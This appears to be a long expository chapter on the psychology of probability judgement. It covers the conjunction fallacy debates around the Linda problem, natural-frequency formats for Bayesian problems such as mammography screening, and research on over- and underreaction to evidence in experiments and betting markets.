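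Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that people who see both categories can correct themselves, and that the heuristic's effect appears when they see only one. They asked separate groups how many women like Linda were "bank tellers" or "bank tellers and active feminists", and the second group's average was higher. Gigerenzer objected, correctly, that no one in such an experiment has contradicted themselves. But if no one would give a higher number for the combination than for bank tellers alone, the averages of two large random groups should show the same order. When they don't, some people must be answering in a way that would make them contradict themselves if they answered both questions separately.

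Hertwig suspected that the word "and" caused the error here too. He repeated the experiment in Munich, and almost a third of the students who read "bank tellers and active feminists" asked whether it meant women who were both or women who were either. The average estimate for that phrase was 337 in 1,000, compared with 132 for "bank tellers". When the wording was "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the average estimate was 125 and the error disappeared.

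After this exchange of replies, Kahneman and Hertwig ran experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) asked separate groups about 100 people like Linda. They also asked about 100 people like James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family, who sounds more like an artist than a Republican. Hertwig and Kahneman both accepted "bank tellers and are feminists" as unambiguous. Hertwig predicted that this wording would remove the error, and Kahneman predicted it would not.

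The experiments differed in how many other categories, such as high school teachers, people had to estimate. The table gives the average estimates, with those from a later replication in the last column.

| Out of 100 people like Linda or James | One other category | No other category | Five other categories | Replication, no other category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
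| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| Republicans and artists | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| Republicans and are artists | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 15.6 |

In the first experiment Kahneman was right about Linda, but the James problem produced no error with any wording. Hertwig then proposed leaving out the extra category, and his prediction came true for both characters. Kahneman, who called this a complete surprise, proposed adding five categories and having people rank all the categories first. The error returned with both wordings.

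Kahneman and Hertwig agreed that extra categories make people compare. In the first experiment, about two-thirds of people gave two estimates that added up to 100, as if every woman had to be either a bank teller or a teacher, and the error was more common among them. Kahneman thought that people judge by resemblance when they compare, and that a single category encourages them to analyse the wording. Hertwig pointed out that the five extra categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21 to 14 and hardly changed the one for "and are feminists". He thought an experimenter can make the error appear or disappear by choosing what else to ask.

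The replication weakens that conclusion. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, recruited 1,032 people online and left out the extra categories, because Hertwig's wording had worked without them. This time it did not work. Estimates for bank tellers who "are feminists" were twice those for bank tellers, and the two wordings of "and" gave practically the same result. The replication is better evidence than the original because it had more than 250 people in each group, against about 96, so the ambiguity of "and" does not explain the Linda result.

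The James problem again produced no error, with estimates for the combination slightly lower than those for Republicans. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that his description is less convincing, since people thought 36 in 100 men like James were artists but 58 in 100 women like Linda were feminists. That may not be enough to explain the difference. The weighted average that Nilsson and colleagues proposed, with a weight of 0.8 on the smaller figure, gives 0.8 × 9.9 + 0.2 × 58.4 = 19.6 for Linda, almost exactly what people said. For James it gives 0.8 × 18.4 + 0.2 × 36.2 = 22, but people said about 15. This is a rough check, because the figures are averages over different people, but it suggests that estimates depend on how well the two parts fit together as well as how likely each one is.

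### Whether one woman can have a probability

Gigerenzer also has a defence that does not depend on how people read the question. In 1991 he argued that researchers had ignored the distinction between single cases and relative frequencies. Frequentist statisticians define a probability as the share of cases in a long series in which something happens. Richard von Mises, one of the founders of this school, wrote that the "probability of death" of a single person has no meaning. Linda is also a single person, so on this view statements about her have no probabilities, and ranking one above another cannot break the rules of probability.

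Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that people do accept probability rules for single cases. For example, almost everyone agrees that a person is more likely to die within a year than within a week. Kahneman and Tversky also thought it unreasonable to be very confident both that a statement is true and that it is false.

Gigerenzer replied that if a patient is close to death, a sensible person may say that death within a week is more likely than death within a year, because they take "within a year" to mean the rest of the year. This is the "and not" reading again, and it does not show that single cases lack probabilities. His better answer was that Kahneman and Tversky were appealing to ordinary people's intuitions to defend a standard by which those intuitions are wrong.

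In *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, the philosopher Peter Vranas (2000) set out Gigerenzer's argument premise by premise. He asked Gigerenzer what he was claiming, and it was less than many readers had assumed. Gigerenzer claimed that because many statisticians are frequentists, Kahneman and Tversky had to justify the standard they used. He did not claim that frequentism is true, or that no standards apply to single cases.

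Vranas replied that "probability" can mean two things here. If it means relative frequency, a single case has none, but that is irrelevant because the experimenters were asking how confident people were. If it means degree of confidence, a single case can have a probability, since people can be more or less confident about it, and their degrees of confidence can obey the rules. A frequentist may refuse to call these degrees of confidence probabilities, but that only changes the name.

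Vranas seems right about this. Suppose, in Edwards's terms, that someone will pay 22 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Linda is a feminist bank teller, but only 5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if she is a bank teller. The second ticket pays out whenever the first does, so this person is making a mistake about one woman, even though no long series is involved.

He also offered the justification that Gigerenzer had asked for. Some theorists have derived the probability rules from simple conditions on consistent preferences, and others have shown that people who break the rules can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that, for any degrees of confidence that break the rules, there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth whatever the facts are. Gigerenzer told Vranas that a norm needs a justification for each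 particular problem, but these proofs do not depend on what the statements are about, so they apply to the Linda problem too.

Gigerenzer's argument is stronger for other problems. Bayes' theorem gives the right answer about an eyewitness or a medical test only if the figures in the problem apply to the case, an assumption the conjunction rule does not need. Vranas agrees that a researcher has to check whether they do.

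The single-case argument also covers too few of the results. Some people gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. The argument does not justify their answers, because the questions were about a group.

### Judging how well the description supports each answer

A more recent theory is that people correctly judge how strongly the evidence supports a statement, rather than how probable the statement is. Evidence supports, or confirms, a statement if it makes the statement more probable than it was before. A statement can gain a lot of support and still be improbable.

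Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of women Linda's age are bank tellers and 0.4% are feminist bank tellers. Among women who fit her description, the figures are 1% and 0.8%. The description halves the probability that Linda is a bank teller and doubles the probability that she is a feminist bank teller. It is therefore evidence against "bank teller" and for "feminist bank teller", although "bank teller" is still more probable.

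This will happen in any problem like Linda's. If the measure of support is the probability after the evidence divided by the probability before it, then

support for "A and B" = support for A × [P(B given A and the evidence) / P(B given A)].

In the example, the share of feminists among bank tellers rises from 20% to 80%, so the second factor is 4 and the product is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Whenever the description makes B more common among cases of A, the combination gains more support than A alone. Vincenzo Crupi, Branden Fitelson and Katya Tentori proposed in 2008 that people follow this relation when they commit the fallacy. *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (2012) describes the formal conditions under which their account holds, and the classic problems meet them.

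A rival explanation is that people are swayed by a very probable B. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs a B that is probable but not supported by the description. A man described as having trained as a chef almost certainly owns a coat, but his training doesn't make that more likely. He probably doesn't write restaurant reviews, but his training makes it more likely that he does. Tentori, Crupi and Selena Russo reported experiments of this kind in 2013 and concluded that support matters more than probability.

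Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2023), in *The conjunction fallacy*, and a fourth co-author noticed a problem with that design. A detail that the description supports is usually also relevant to the conversation, and a coat is not. In two experiments they made B relevant without changing its probability or its support, and more people committed the fallacy. Relevance therefore has an effect of its own, and some of what Tentori's group attributed to support may be due to it. *Coherence and the Conjunction Fallacy* (2025) deals with a related proposal, that the error is more likely when the events fit together well. ("Coherence" here means that the parts of a story fit, which has nothing to do with obeying the probability rules.)

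This account is better at explaining the ranking than at showing that it isn't a mistake. Someone who reports support when asked about probability has answered a different question, which is what Kahneman and Tversky said about people who judge by resemblance. The ranking can be excused only if the person takes "probable" to mean "supported by the description". A bet rules out that reading, because whether a ticket pays out depends on what is true about Linda.

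### The same error without a story

Problems that don't describe a person can show whether the error depends on misreading a description. In one such task, a player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag with 2 blue and 8 red. A team of two wins only if both draw blue, one from a bag like the single player's and the other from a bag with 8 blue and 2 red. The single player's chance is 20%, and the team's is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. Fisk and Slattery found in 2005 that 29% of adults thought the team was more likely to win in a task like this, and 9% did when the single player had the bag with 8 blue chips.

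Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, gave adults and children as young as four tasks with chips, along with questions like the Linda problem about people's characters. Adults who made more errors on the chip tasks also made more on the character questions. Since the chip tasks leave little to misunderstand, this is some evidence that part of the Linda error is a real difficulty with combinations. But errors were much rarer on the chip tasks than they usually are on character questions, so most of the Linda effect must come from the description or the wording.

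Thinking aloud reduced the adults' errors about characters but not about chips, which also suggests that the two kinds of error have different causes. Slowing down may help people notice that they are judging resemblance, or reconsider what the question means, but it doesn't teach them how to combine two probabilities.

Marshall and Meins studied children because an error that comes from resemblance should grow with age, as people learn what a typical feminist or accountant is like. In their earlier work, children under ten answered the character problems at chance level, and descriptions began to affect answers as they do in adults only from about age ten. In the new studies, errors on the two tasks were associated in 10- and 11-year-olds but not in younger children. This fits Kahneman and Tversky's account, but it fits Hertwig and Gigerenzer's about as well, because children also have to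 learn to work out what a speaker means.

### What the more able reasoners say

In 2000 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West argued that if more able people tend to give one answer, that is a reason to prefer the standard that makes it correct. In their studies, students with higher scores on college admission tests were more likely to obey the conjunction rule in the Linda problem. Stanovich and West also used this result against the conversational defence. If choosing "feminist bank teller" were an intelligent inference about what the experimenter meant, they argued, the more able students should choose it more often, but they chose it less often.

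One reply is that people who do well in tests are good at recognising a test. They may see a disguised mathematics problem where others see a question about a woman's life. If so, their answers show how they read the question, not which reading is more reasonable. Another reply is that able people can agree and be wrong, so Gigerenzer's objection to Kahneman and Tversky's appeal to public opinion also applies to an appeal to the opinion of able people. Able people also don't always follow the rule, since most of the doctoral students in decision science whom Tversky and Kahneman tested broke it.

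The case for the conjunction rule therefore depends on the arguments Vranas collected, and the test scores add little to it. The scores are more useful as evidence about the people who got the problem wrong. If those people had merely failed to see that the question was about chances, they should have corrected their answer when asked to bet on it, but in the experiments by Sides and colleagues they did not.

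## Whether counts and experience remove the errors

Students rarely broke the conjunction rule when Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers. Gigerenzer similarly argues that people who seem to neglect base rates in problems that call for Bayes' theorem are often just struggling with percentages. Hertwig and others go further and blame the use of written problems, because people often judge events well when they learn about them by watching them.

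### The mammography problem

A woman of forty who goes for routine breast screening has a 1% chance of having cancer. If she has it, there is an 80% chance that her mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, will be positive. If she doesn't, the chance is still 9.6%. If her mammogram is positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

David Eddy reported in 1982 that 95 of 100 doctors put the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer between 70% and 80%. The correct figure is about 8%. In his example, women without cancer outnumber women with it by 99 to 1, so most positive results come from healthy women.

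The same facts can be stated as counts. Ten of every 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Among the 990 women without cancer, 95 also test positive.

| Step | From probabilities | From counts |
|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 990 (stated) |
| Cancer and a positive test | 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008 | 8 (stated) |
| No cancer and a positive test | 0.99 × 0.096 = 0.095 | 95 (stated) |
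| All positive tests | 0.008 + 0.095 = 0.103 | 8 + 95 = 103 |
| Share of positives with cancer | 0.008 / 0.103 = 7.8% | 8 / 103 = 7.8% |

Someone who starts from the counts skips a subtraction and two multiplications, and works in whole numbers until the last step.

Counts like these, all taken from one population, are natural frequencies, and they already include the base rate. If cancer were ten times as common, 80 women with cancer and about 86 without it would test positive, and the answer would be 80 out of 166, or 48%. A person could get this right from those two counts alone, without thinking about the base rate. The rates of 80% and 9.6% stay the same however common cancer is, so someone who used only those would give the same answer at either base rate.

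Counts from separate groups cannot be combined directly. If a leaflet says that 80 of every 100 women with cancer test positive, and 96 of every 1,000 without it, dividing 80 by 80 + 96 gives 45%. This is the wrong figure for the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer, because the sizes of the two groups don't reflect how common cancer is in the population.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 Bayesian reasoning problems. They accepted an answer only if it was right to within rounding and the student's written working showed a valid method. The students solved 16% of the problems when the information was given as probabilities and 46% when it was given as counts.

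Students went wrong with the probabilities in several ways. Of their 433 answers, 67 repeated the detection rate, which is 80% in the mammography problem. Another 30 came from subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate, which gives 70.4%. Both methods ignore the base rate. A further 39 answers came from multiplying the base rate by the detection rate, which gives 0.8% but leaves out the healthy women who test positive.

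Doctors also do better with counts. According to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), doctors given counts answered correctly 46% of the time, and counts helped in each of four diagnostic problems.

Other researchers have mostly found lower success rates. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) pooled 90 results from 30 papers and found that counts helped on average, but less when both versions of a problem came with pictures or had fewer numbers to combine. Their full meta-analysis a year later covered 226 estimates from 35 articles. On average, 4% of people solved the problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, a sixfold increase that still removed only about a fifth of the errors.

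### Two explanations of why counts help

Brase and Hill (2015) point out in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* that researchers largely agree about which versions of these problems people find easier. Researchers disagree, however, about why those versions are easier.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage think counts help because the human mind evolved to work with them. They imagine an old doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people, 10 of them with a new disease. Eight of the 10 had a certain symptom, and so did 95 of the others. To judge how likely a new patient with the symptom is to have the disease, the doctor needs to remember only the 8 and the 95. People learned from individual cases like this long before percentages became common in the 19th century. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage think psychologists were wrong to conclude from problems in percentages that people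 cannot reason as Bayes' theorem requires, just as it would be wrong to conclude that a pocket calculator cannot multiply because it fails when given binary numbers.

The rival explanation is that counts help because people can see that one group lies inside another. The 8 women with cancer and a positive test are among the 103 with a positive test, so the answer is 8 out of 103. Researchers call these groups nested sets. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and Computation in Bayesian Problem Solving*, list a dozen or so papers that argue for this view. Tversky and Kahneman had already explained the lower error rate in their health survey in much the same way.

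Both explanations predict that people will make fewer errors with natural frequencies than with percentages, so that result doesn't favour either one. Problems that present counts without nesting, or nesting without counts, are more informative.

Counts hardly help unless they are nested, so that each smaller group is part of a larger one. *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) reports seven experiments. In one of them, 23% of people solved a screening problem with natural frequencies, but only 4% did when the counts came from separate groups. This contradicts the idea that any counts will do, but not the claim of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, who meant the counts that a person would collect by meeting cases one after another, which are always nested.

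Nesting seems to help even without counts. Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez reported in 2001 that people do as well with one person's chances as with counts, provided the chances are nested. For example, a woman might have 10 chances in 1,000 of having cancer, with a positive test in 8 of those 10. This favours the nested-sets account, although a defender of the evolutionary account can reply that 8 chances out of 10 is still a count.

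Other results are hard to reconcile with the nested-sets account. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also wrote shorter versions of their problems. In the probability version, 10.3% of women test positive and 0.8% both test positive and have cancer. In the count version, the figures are 103 and 8 out of every 1,000. In both versions, the smaller group lies inside the larger one and the answer takes only one division. Yet students solved 28% of the probability problems and 50% of the count problems. *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, by Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues (2015), reports that people also did better when they could move cards while they thought, even if the problem gave probabilities for a single event. Making all the groups explicit in the pack of cards did not fully explain the benefit.

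Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer (2014), in *Ecological Rationality or Nested Sets?*, used differences between people to compare two explanations of why counts help. If evolution has made counts easy to process automatically, they should help people whether or not they are inclined to think hard. On the nested-sets account, people have to work out how the groups fit together, so counts should help careful thinkers more. Differences in how people think did predict their success, which fits the nested-sets account better.

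The evidence slightly favours the nested-sets explanation. Observing cases one at a time always produces nested counts, so an ability that evolved for such counts would look very like an ability to reason about nested groups. None of these experiments can show whether people reason well about nested groups because their ancestors observed cases one at a time.

### People who turn the counts back into percentages

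Many people who are given counts don't use them, which is odd if counts suit the mind so well. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, asked 180 students in Regensburg to solve two problems, one given in probabilities and one in counts, and to write down their calculations. The count problem asked for a proportion, so that students could answer with either a count or a percentage.

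In 49% of the problems with counts, students turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating. They turned probabilities into counts in only 18% of the problems with probabilities.

| Figures in the problem | Figures the student used | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Counts | 61% |
| Probabilities | Counts | 53% |
| Probabilities | Probabilities | 13% |
| Counts | Probabilities | 9% |

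Students' success depended far more on whether they calculated with counts than on whether the problem was written in counts. Some of this could be because better students chose counts. But the 42 students preparing to teach mathematics at academic high schools used counts no more often than the other students, though they solved 50% of the problems and the others solved 21%.

Weber and colleagues blame schooling for students' tendency to convert counts into probabilities. German textbooks rely more and more on probabilities as pupils get older, even for problems that start with counts. In Abraham Luchins's 1942 experiments, people learned a complicated way to measure out water with three jars, and most kept using it when a much simpler way would have worked. The Regensburg students may likewise have kept using a formula they learned at school. Most of them were training to teach mathematics,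 so people who remember less school mathematics might convert counts less often.

### Reading the problem

The wording matters as well as the numbers. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich tested 4,909 adults in Britain on medical screening problems. The usual wording from earlier research, in a problem about a prenatal test, is that "12 of every 15 such women" will have a positive result. Their improved wording says who the 15 women are, and then continues, "In addition to those 12 women, 799 women will also have a positive result". This makes clear which women the numbers refer to, and hints that readers should add the 12 and the 799.

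When the problems gave counts in the usual wording, only 1% to 4% of people solved them, and in two of the three direct comparisons people given counts did no better than people given probabilities. With the improved wording, 10% to 28% solved them. In one experiment, the researchers set out the calculation as plain arithmetic, with no story, and 87% got it right. So most people can do the arithmetic but cannot work out from the story which calculation they need.

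This weakens Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's argument that counts help by saving arithmetic, at least for this group. It fits the nested-sets account, since the new wording makes it clearer which women belong to which set. But the researchers did not improve the wording of the probability versions in the same way, so it is unclear how much the counts themselves contributed to the success of the new wording.

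The share of correct answers also does not show how far off the wrong answers were. In the first experiment, 100 of every 10,000 people had diabetes. A genetic test was positive for 95 of these and for 4,950 of the 9,900 others, so the right answer was 95 out of 5,045, or 1.9%. With the usual wording, 2 of the 198 people who got counts gave this answer, while 70 gave the base rate, mostly as 100 out of 10,000. Kahneman and Tversky's volunteers had made the opposite mistake, setting the base rate aside. Because the test was nearly useless, the answer of 1% was nearly right. The typical answer was 1.2 percentage points off with counts and 53 points off with probabilities. Counts made people much more accurate, although hardly anyone used Bayes' theorem.

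### Watching events happen

Natural frequencies copy what people would learn from watching cases, but they are still a written summary. Lejarraga and Hertwig, who classified 604 experiments by method, argue that psychologists changed their minds about human judgement partly because they stopped letting participants watch cases. The table compares the experiments behind Peterson and Beach's favourable review of 1967 with those in Kahneman and Tversky's four papers of 1971 to 1973.

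| | Peterson and Beach's review (163 experiments) | Kahneman and Tversky (30 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave feedback | 56% | 0% |
| Gave practice | 40% | 7% |
| Used real objects, such as chips or dice | 66% | 3% |
| Asked about people | 3% | 78% |
| Typical number of answers per person | 77.5 | 3 |

Participants received money or another reward in 37% of the older experiments and 33% of the newer ones, so incentives do not explain the change in conclusions.

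Kahneman and Tversky's method then became the usual one. In experiments on Bayesian reasoning after 1974, people rarely got practice or feedback and typically gave 7 answers. Lejarraga and Hertwig also examined 43 later experiments on the conjunction fallacy. Most used written descriptions of people and gave participants no practice or feedback. A typical participant gave 16 answers.

The two sets of experiments differ in feedback, practice, materials and subject matter. Any of these could explain their different conclusions, which do not show which method was the fairer test. Lejarraga and Hertwig also say that people's accuracy in the two sets cannot be compared, because the researchers reported different things. Edwards's group plotted hundreds of estimates for each of five people, while Kahneman and Tversky gave the typical single answer of groups of about 56. Edwards's volunteers still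 showed conservatism after practice and feedback.

Better evidence comes from experiments that give people the same facts in different ways. In 2017, Bonnie Armstrong and Julia Spaniol tested 160 adults on two invented diseases. People who read the statistics made errors about five times as large as those made by people who watched a slideshow of patients with their test results. In *Experiencing statistical information improves children's and adults' inferences* (2022), Schulze and Hertwig tested 100 adults and 100 children aged 8 to 11. The adults solved 18% of Bayesian problems correctly when they read the statistics and 79% when they saw the cases one by one. Children also did better with cases, and seeing cases helped both groups on problems about the conjunction rule.

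These are large effects, much larger than the average benefit of counts. But watching the cases also changes the problem. Someone who has seen the patients can answer by remembering how many of those with a positive test were ill, as the old doctor does, without using the base rate or the detection rate. A correct answer therefore does not show that they can combine a base rate with new evidence. Counting may be enough for a doctor with thousands of past patients, but a patient with a leaflet has to combine the figures.

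The slideshows in these experiments also showed representative cases, but the cases people encounter in life may not be representative. Suppose someone learns about mammograms from 50 women. Only 8 in 1,000 women have cancer and also test positive, so there is a 67% chance that none of the 50 does. Someone who saw no such case would conclude that a positive mammogram never means cancer. Lejarraga and Hertwig acknowledge this danger and cite research on gambles in which people who learned by experience acted as if rare events mattered less than they should, while people who read the probabilities acted as if rare events mattered more than they should.

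People also do not always make the best use of a base rate they have learned. In an experiment by Melvin Manis and colleagues, people predicted from photographs whether someone was in favour of seat belts. Those who learned from feedback that 80% were in favour predicted "in favour" about 80% of the time, while those without feedback did so about half the time. If the photographs were no guide, predicting "in favour" every time would have been right in 80% of cases, and predicting it 80% of the time would have been right in 68%.

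Experience might also explain why babies seem to be good at statistics and adults seem to be bad at it. Schulze and Hertwig (2021), in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, suggest that the difference comes from the tests, because babies watch events and adults read about them. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The power of learning from experience*, Hertwig concludes that our intuitions are "by no means as irrational as has long been suggested". But babies cannot state a probability, so they show at most which of two things they expect, and a crude rule can be enough to produce that expectation.

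### Combinations people have seen for themselves

Experience does not always remove errors about combinations. In the experiment by Nilsson and colleagues, students who watched marbles being drawn from boxes still overestimated the chance of drawing particular pairs. They had learned about each box separately and had never seen the pairs drawn, so they had to work out the chances instead of relying on memory.

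*The conjunction fallacy in perception*, a poster by Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger at a vision science conference in May 2026, reports two experiments with shapes and patterns. In the first, 41 people watched a stream of abstract images and judged the probability of single features and of combinations of features. They learned which features were typical of each kind of image, so they could have judged by resemblance, as people do in the Linda problem. But they rarely broke the conjunction rule, and making a feature more or less typical had no significant effect on how often they did.

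In the second experiment, 56 people judged images that varied in colour, shape and pattern. Their error rates came close to those in the original written problems only when they had to rank several statements at once, or keep earlier estimates in mind to stay consistent. They made fewer errors when they judged one combination and one of its parts, and fewer ranking errors if they had estimated the probabilities first.

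Molnár and colleagues conclude that these errors have less to do with resemblance than with how much people have to compare at once. Extra categories had brought back the error about Linda in Kahneman and Hertwig's joint experiments. Kahneman thought that comparing leads people to judge by resemblance, whereas Molnár and colleagues think that it overloads them. Their result counts against Kahneman's reading, but their first experiment had only 41 people and could easily have missed a modest effect of resemblance. An abstract pattern also evokes a much weaker stereotype than a feminist does.

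## Why people overreact to some evidence and underreact to other evidence

In Edwards's experiments with bags of chips, people changed their opinions too little. In the experiment with engineers and lawyers, people ignored the base rate after reading a description that pointed to neither profession. No single fixed rule explains both results. If people always stayed close to their starting point, they would have kept using the base rate, and if they always trusted the newest information, they would not have been too cautious about the chips.

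Economists face the same puzzle outside the laboratory, where stock prices seem to swing more than the news justifies. According to Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), a recurring theme of this research is that the direction of the error changes from setting to setting.

Each of the main views of probability judgement suggests an explanation. People may replace the question with an easier one, and which easier question they answer may depend on the wording. They may use a shortcut that works for the evidence they usually see but fails on unusual evidence. Or they may judge the strength of evidence imprecisely and pull their estimate towards a default.

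### Separate weights for the base rate and the evidence

Underreacting to evidence and neglecting the base rate are not opposites, because one person can do both at once. The economist David Grether separated them in 1980 by giving each part of Bayes' theorem its own exponent:

judged odds = (odds before the evidence)^α × (likelihood ratio)^γ.

For a Bayesian, α and γ are both 1. If γ is below 1, the person treats the evidence as weaker than it is, which economists call underinference. If γ is above 1, the person overinfers. An α below 1 is base-rate neglect.

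Suppose 80% of the balls in urn A are green and 20% of the balls in urn B are green. A computer picks urn A with 25% probability and urn B otherwise, then draws one ball at random from the urn it picked. The ball is green. The odds for urn A start at 1 to 3 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the correct odds after the draw are 4 to 3.

| Judge | α | γ | Judged odds for urn A | Judged probability |
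|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 57% |
| Underinfers | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Neglects the base rate | 0.5 | 1 | 2.31 | 70% |
| Does both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 54% |

The person with both faults is almost right, so one problem cannot reveal them. Researchers therefore vary the starting odds and the evidence across many problems. Taking logarithms turns Grether's formula into

log(judged odds) = α × log(odds before) + γ × log(likelihood ratio),

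and a regression on people's answers then estimates α and γ. If both urns are equally likely at the start, the odds before are 1, and 1 to any power is still 1. Base-rate neglect then cannot affect the answer, and any error must come from how the person treats the evidence.

*Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* (Kopp, 2025) cites pooled results from experiments in which people saw balls drawn from an urn one at a time. They gave nearly full weight to their earlier opinion (0.90 to 0.95) but less than half to the new evidence (0.33 to 0.47).

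Different mistakes can produce a low α. *Base-rate neglect* (Zultan, 2026) distinguishes ignoring the base rate, as if both possibilities were equally likely, from confusing the chance of the evidence given the hypothesis with the chance of the hypothesis given the evidence. In the mammography problem, ignoring the base rate gives 80 / (80 + 9.6), or 89%, while confusing the two chances gives the detection rate of 80%. In the urn problem both mistakes give 80%, so the answer doesn't show which one a person made. Someone who confuses the two chances is answering a different question, while assuming even odds is closer to falling back on a default.

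### Weak and strong evidence

In *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, Benjamin (2018) reviewed this research for economists. The published version concludes that underinference is "by far the dominant direction of bias". In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) noticed a gap in the evidence for this. In the studies where people saw a single ball or chip from one of two mirror-image containers, it always matched at least 60% of one container's contents, so these studies had not tested weaker evidence.

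In one experiment, 500 people recruited online learned about a green deck with more spades than diamonds and a purple deck with more diamonds than spades. A computer picked one of the decks with equal probability and showed one card from it, and people judged how likely it was that the card came from each deck. The share of the more common suit ranged from just over 50% to 95%.

Almost everyone moved in the right direction. People treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. If S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the average answers fit

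perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76.

For a deck with 55% spades, this formula gives a judgement of about 56.5% after a spade. For a deck with 90% spades, it gives 83%. People overinfer below about 64% and underinfer above it, and at about 64% they get the strength right on average. Overinference from a single weak card is at most a percentage point or two, so it matters mainly to people who hear weak news repeatedly.

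Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence because they know which way it points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. In the extreme case, someone who knows only that the news is good reacts equally to all good news, whether weak or strong. Someone with a rough estimate of the strength adjusts it part of the way towards a moderate value. The theory predicts that the pattern should be stronger when people's estimates are less precise. Consistent with this, it was stronger in people whose answers were more erratic, in early rounds, and in people who scored lower on a short test of careful thinking.

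This supports the idea that people's estimates are imprecise and pulled towards a default, but not the default in the noise models described earlier. In those models, estimates of the probability itself are pulled towards 50%. When the decks start out equally likely, that can only make people react too little, whatever the card. To explain why people infer too much from weak cards, the default has to be a middling strength of evidence instead.

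The other two views can also explain the pattern. A person who replaces "how strongly does this card point to the green deck?" with "does it point to the green deck?" will react much the same to weak and strong evidence. And if most of the evidence a person meets is moderately strong, treating all evidence as moderately strong is a sensible shortcut. It would even be the best policy for someone who knew how strong evidence usually is and how unreliable their own estimates are.

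If people learn the default from experience, it should differ between settings. In another experiment, 500 basketball fans judged a team's chance of winning after it made or missed a shot in different quarters of an invented game. The correct answers came from a model based on past games. A basket in the first quarter changes a team's chance of winning only a little, and one in the fourth changes it much more. The fans knew this, but they gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the weight they deserved and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of the weight they deserved.

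In the formula fitted to the fans' answers, fans switch from overreacting to underreacting when the evidence is as strong as a card from a 55% deck, well below the 64% in the card experiment. This is what one would expect if fans had learned that a single basket is usually weak evidence. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tasks differ in many ways and nobody varied the participants' experience.

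The formula explains only part of the underreaction that Edwards found. It gives about 90% for his 8 red and 4 blue chips, which are slightly stronger evidence than any card in the experiment. The correct answer is 97%, and people typically said 70%. Something else must lower people's answers when the evidence comes in several pieces. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength.

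Some apparent overinference may be a different error. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024), in *Belief Bias Identification*, asked people for a whole distribution of beliefs and estimated several biases at once. The most common was the hot-hand fallacy, the expectation that a streak will continue. Overinference was less common than it had seemed once the analysis accounted for such biases.

### Betting and stock markets

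People in an experiment have little at stake, so Augenblick and colleagues also studied markets in which people bet real money. Their sports data came from Betfair, an exchange where people bet against one another, and covered more than 5 million trades on about 260,000 events between 2006 and 2014. The odds in each trade imply a probability. For example, odds of 3 to 1 against a team imply a 25% chance of winning.

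Nobody knows the correct probability at each moment of a match, so the researchers used a test that does not need it. For a Bayesian, the movement in beliefs must on average equal the reduction in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. The uncertainty of a probability P is P × (1 − P), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

Suppose a bettor gives a team a 50% chance, hears news that justifies 60%, and then learns the result. Uncertainty falls by 0.25 overall. A Bayesian's movement averages

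0.1² + 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.25,

which matches. A bettor who overreacts and goes to 70% has an average movement of 0.2² + 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.7² = 0.29, and one who stops at 55% has 0.245. Too much movement is a sign of overreaction, and too little is a sign of underreaction.

In all five sports, from soccer to ice hockey, the odds moved too much early in the game, when most news is weak, and too little near the end, when news is strong. In basketball the switch from overreaction to underreaction came around the end of the third quarter, much as it did among the fans in the experiment. The early excess movement was modest. In basketball it was about the same as if the probability rose three percentage points and fell back every five or six minutes for no reason.

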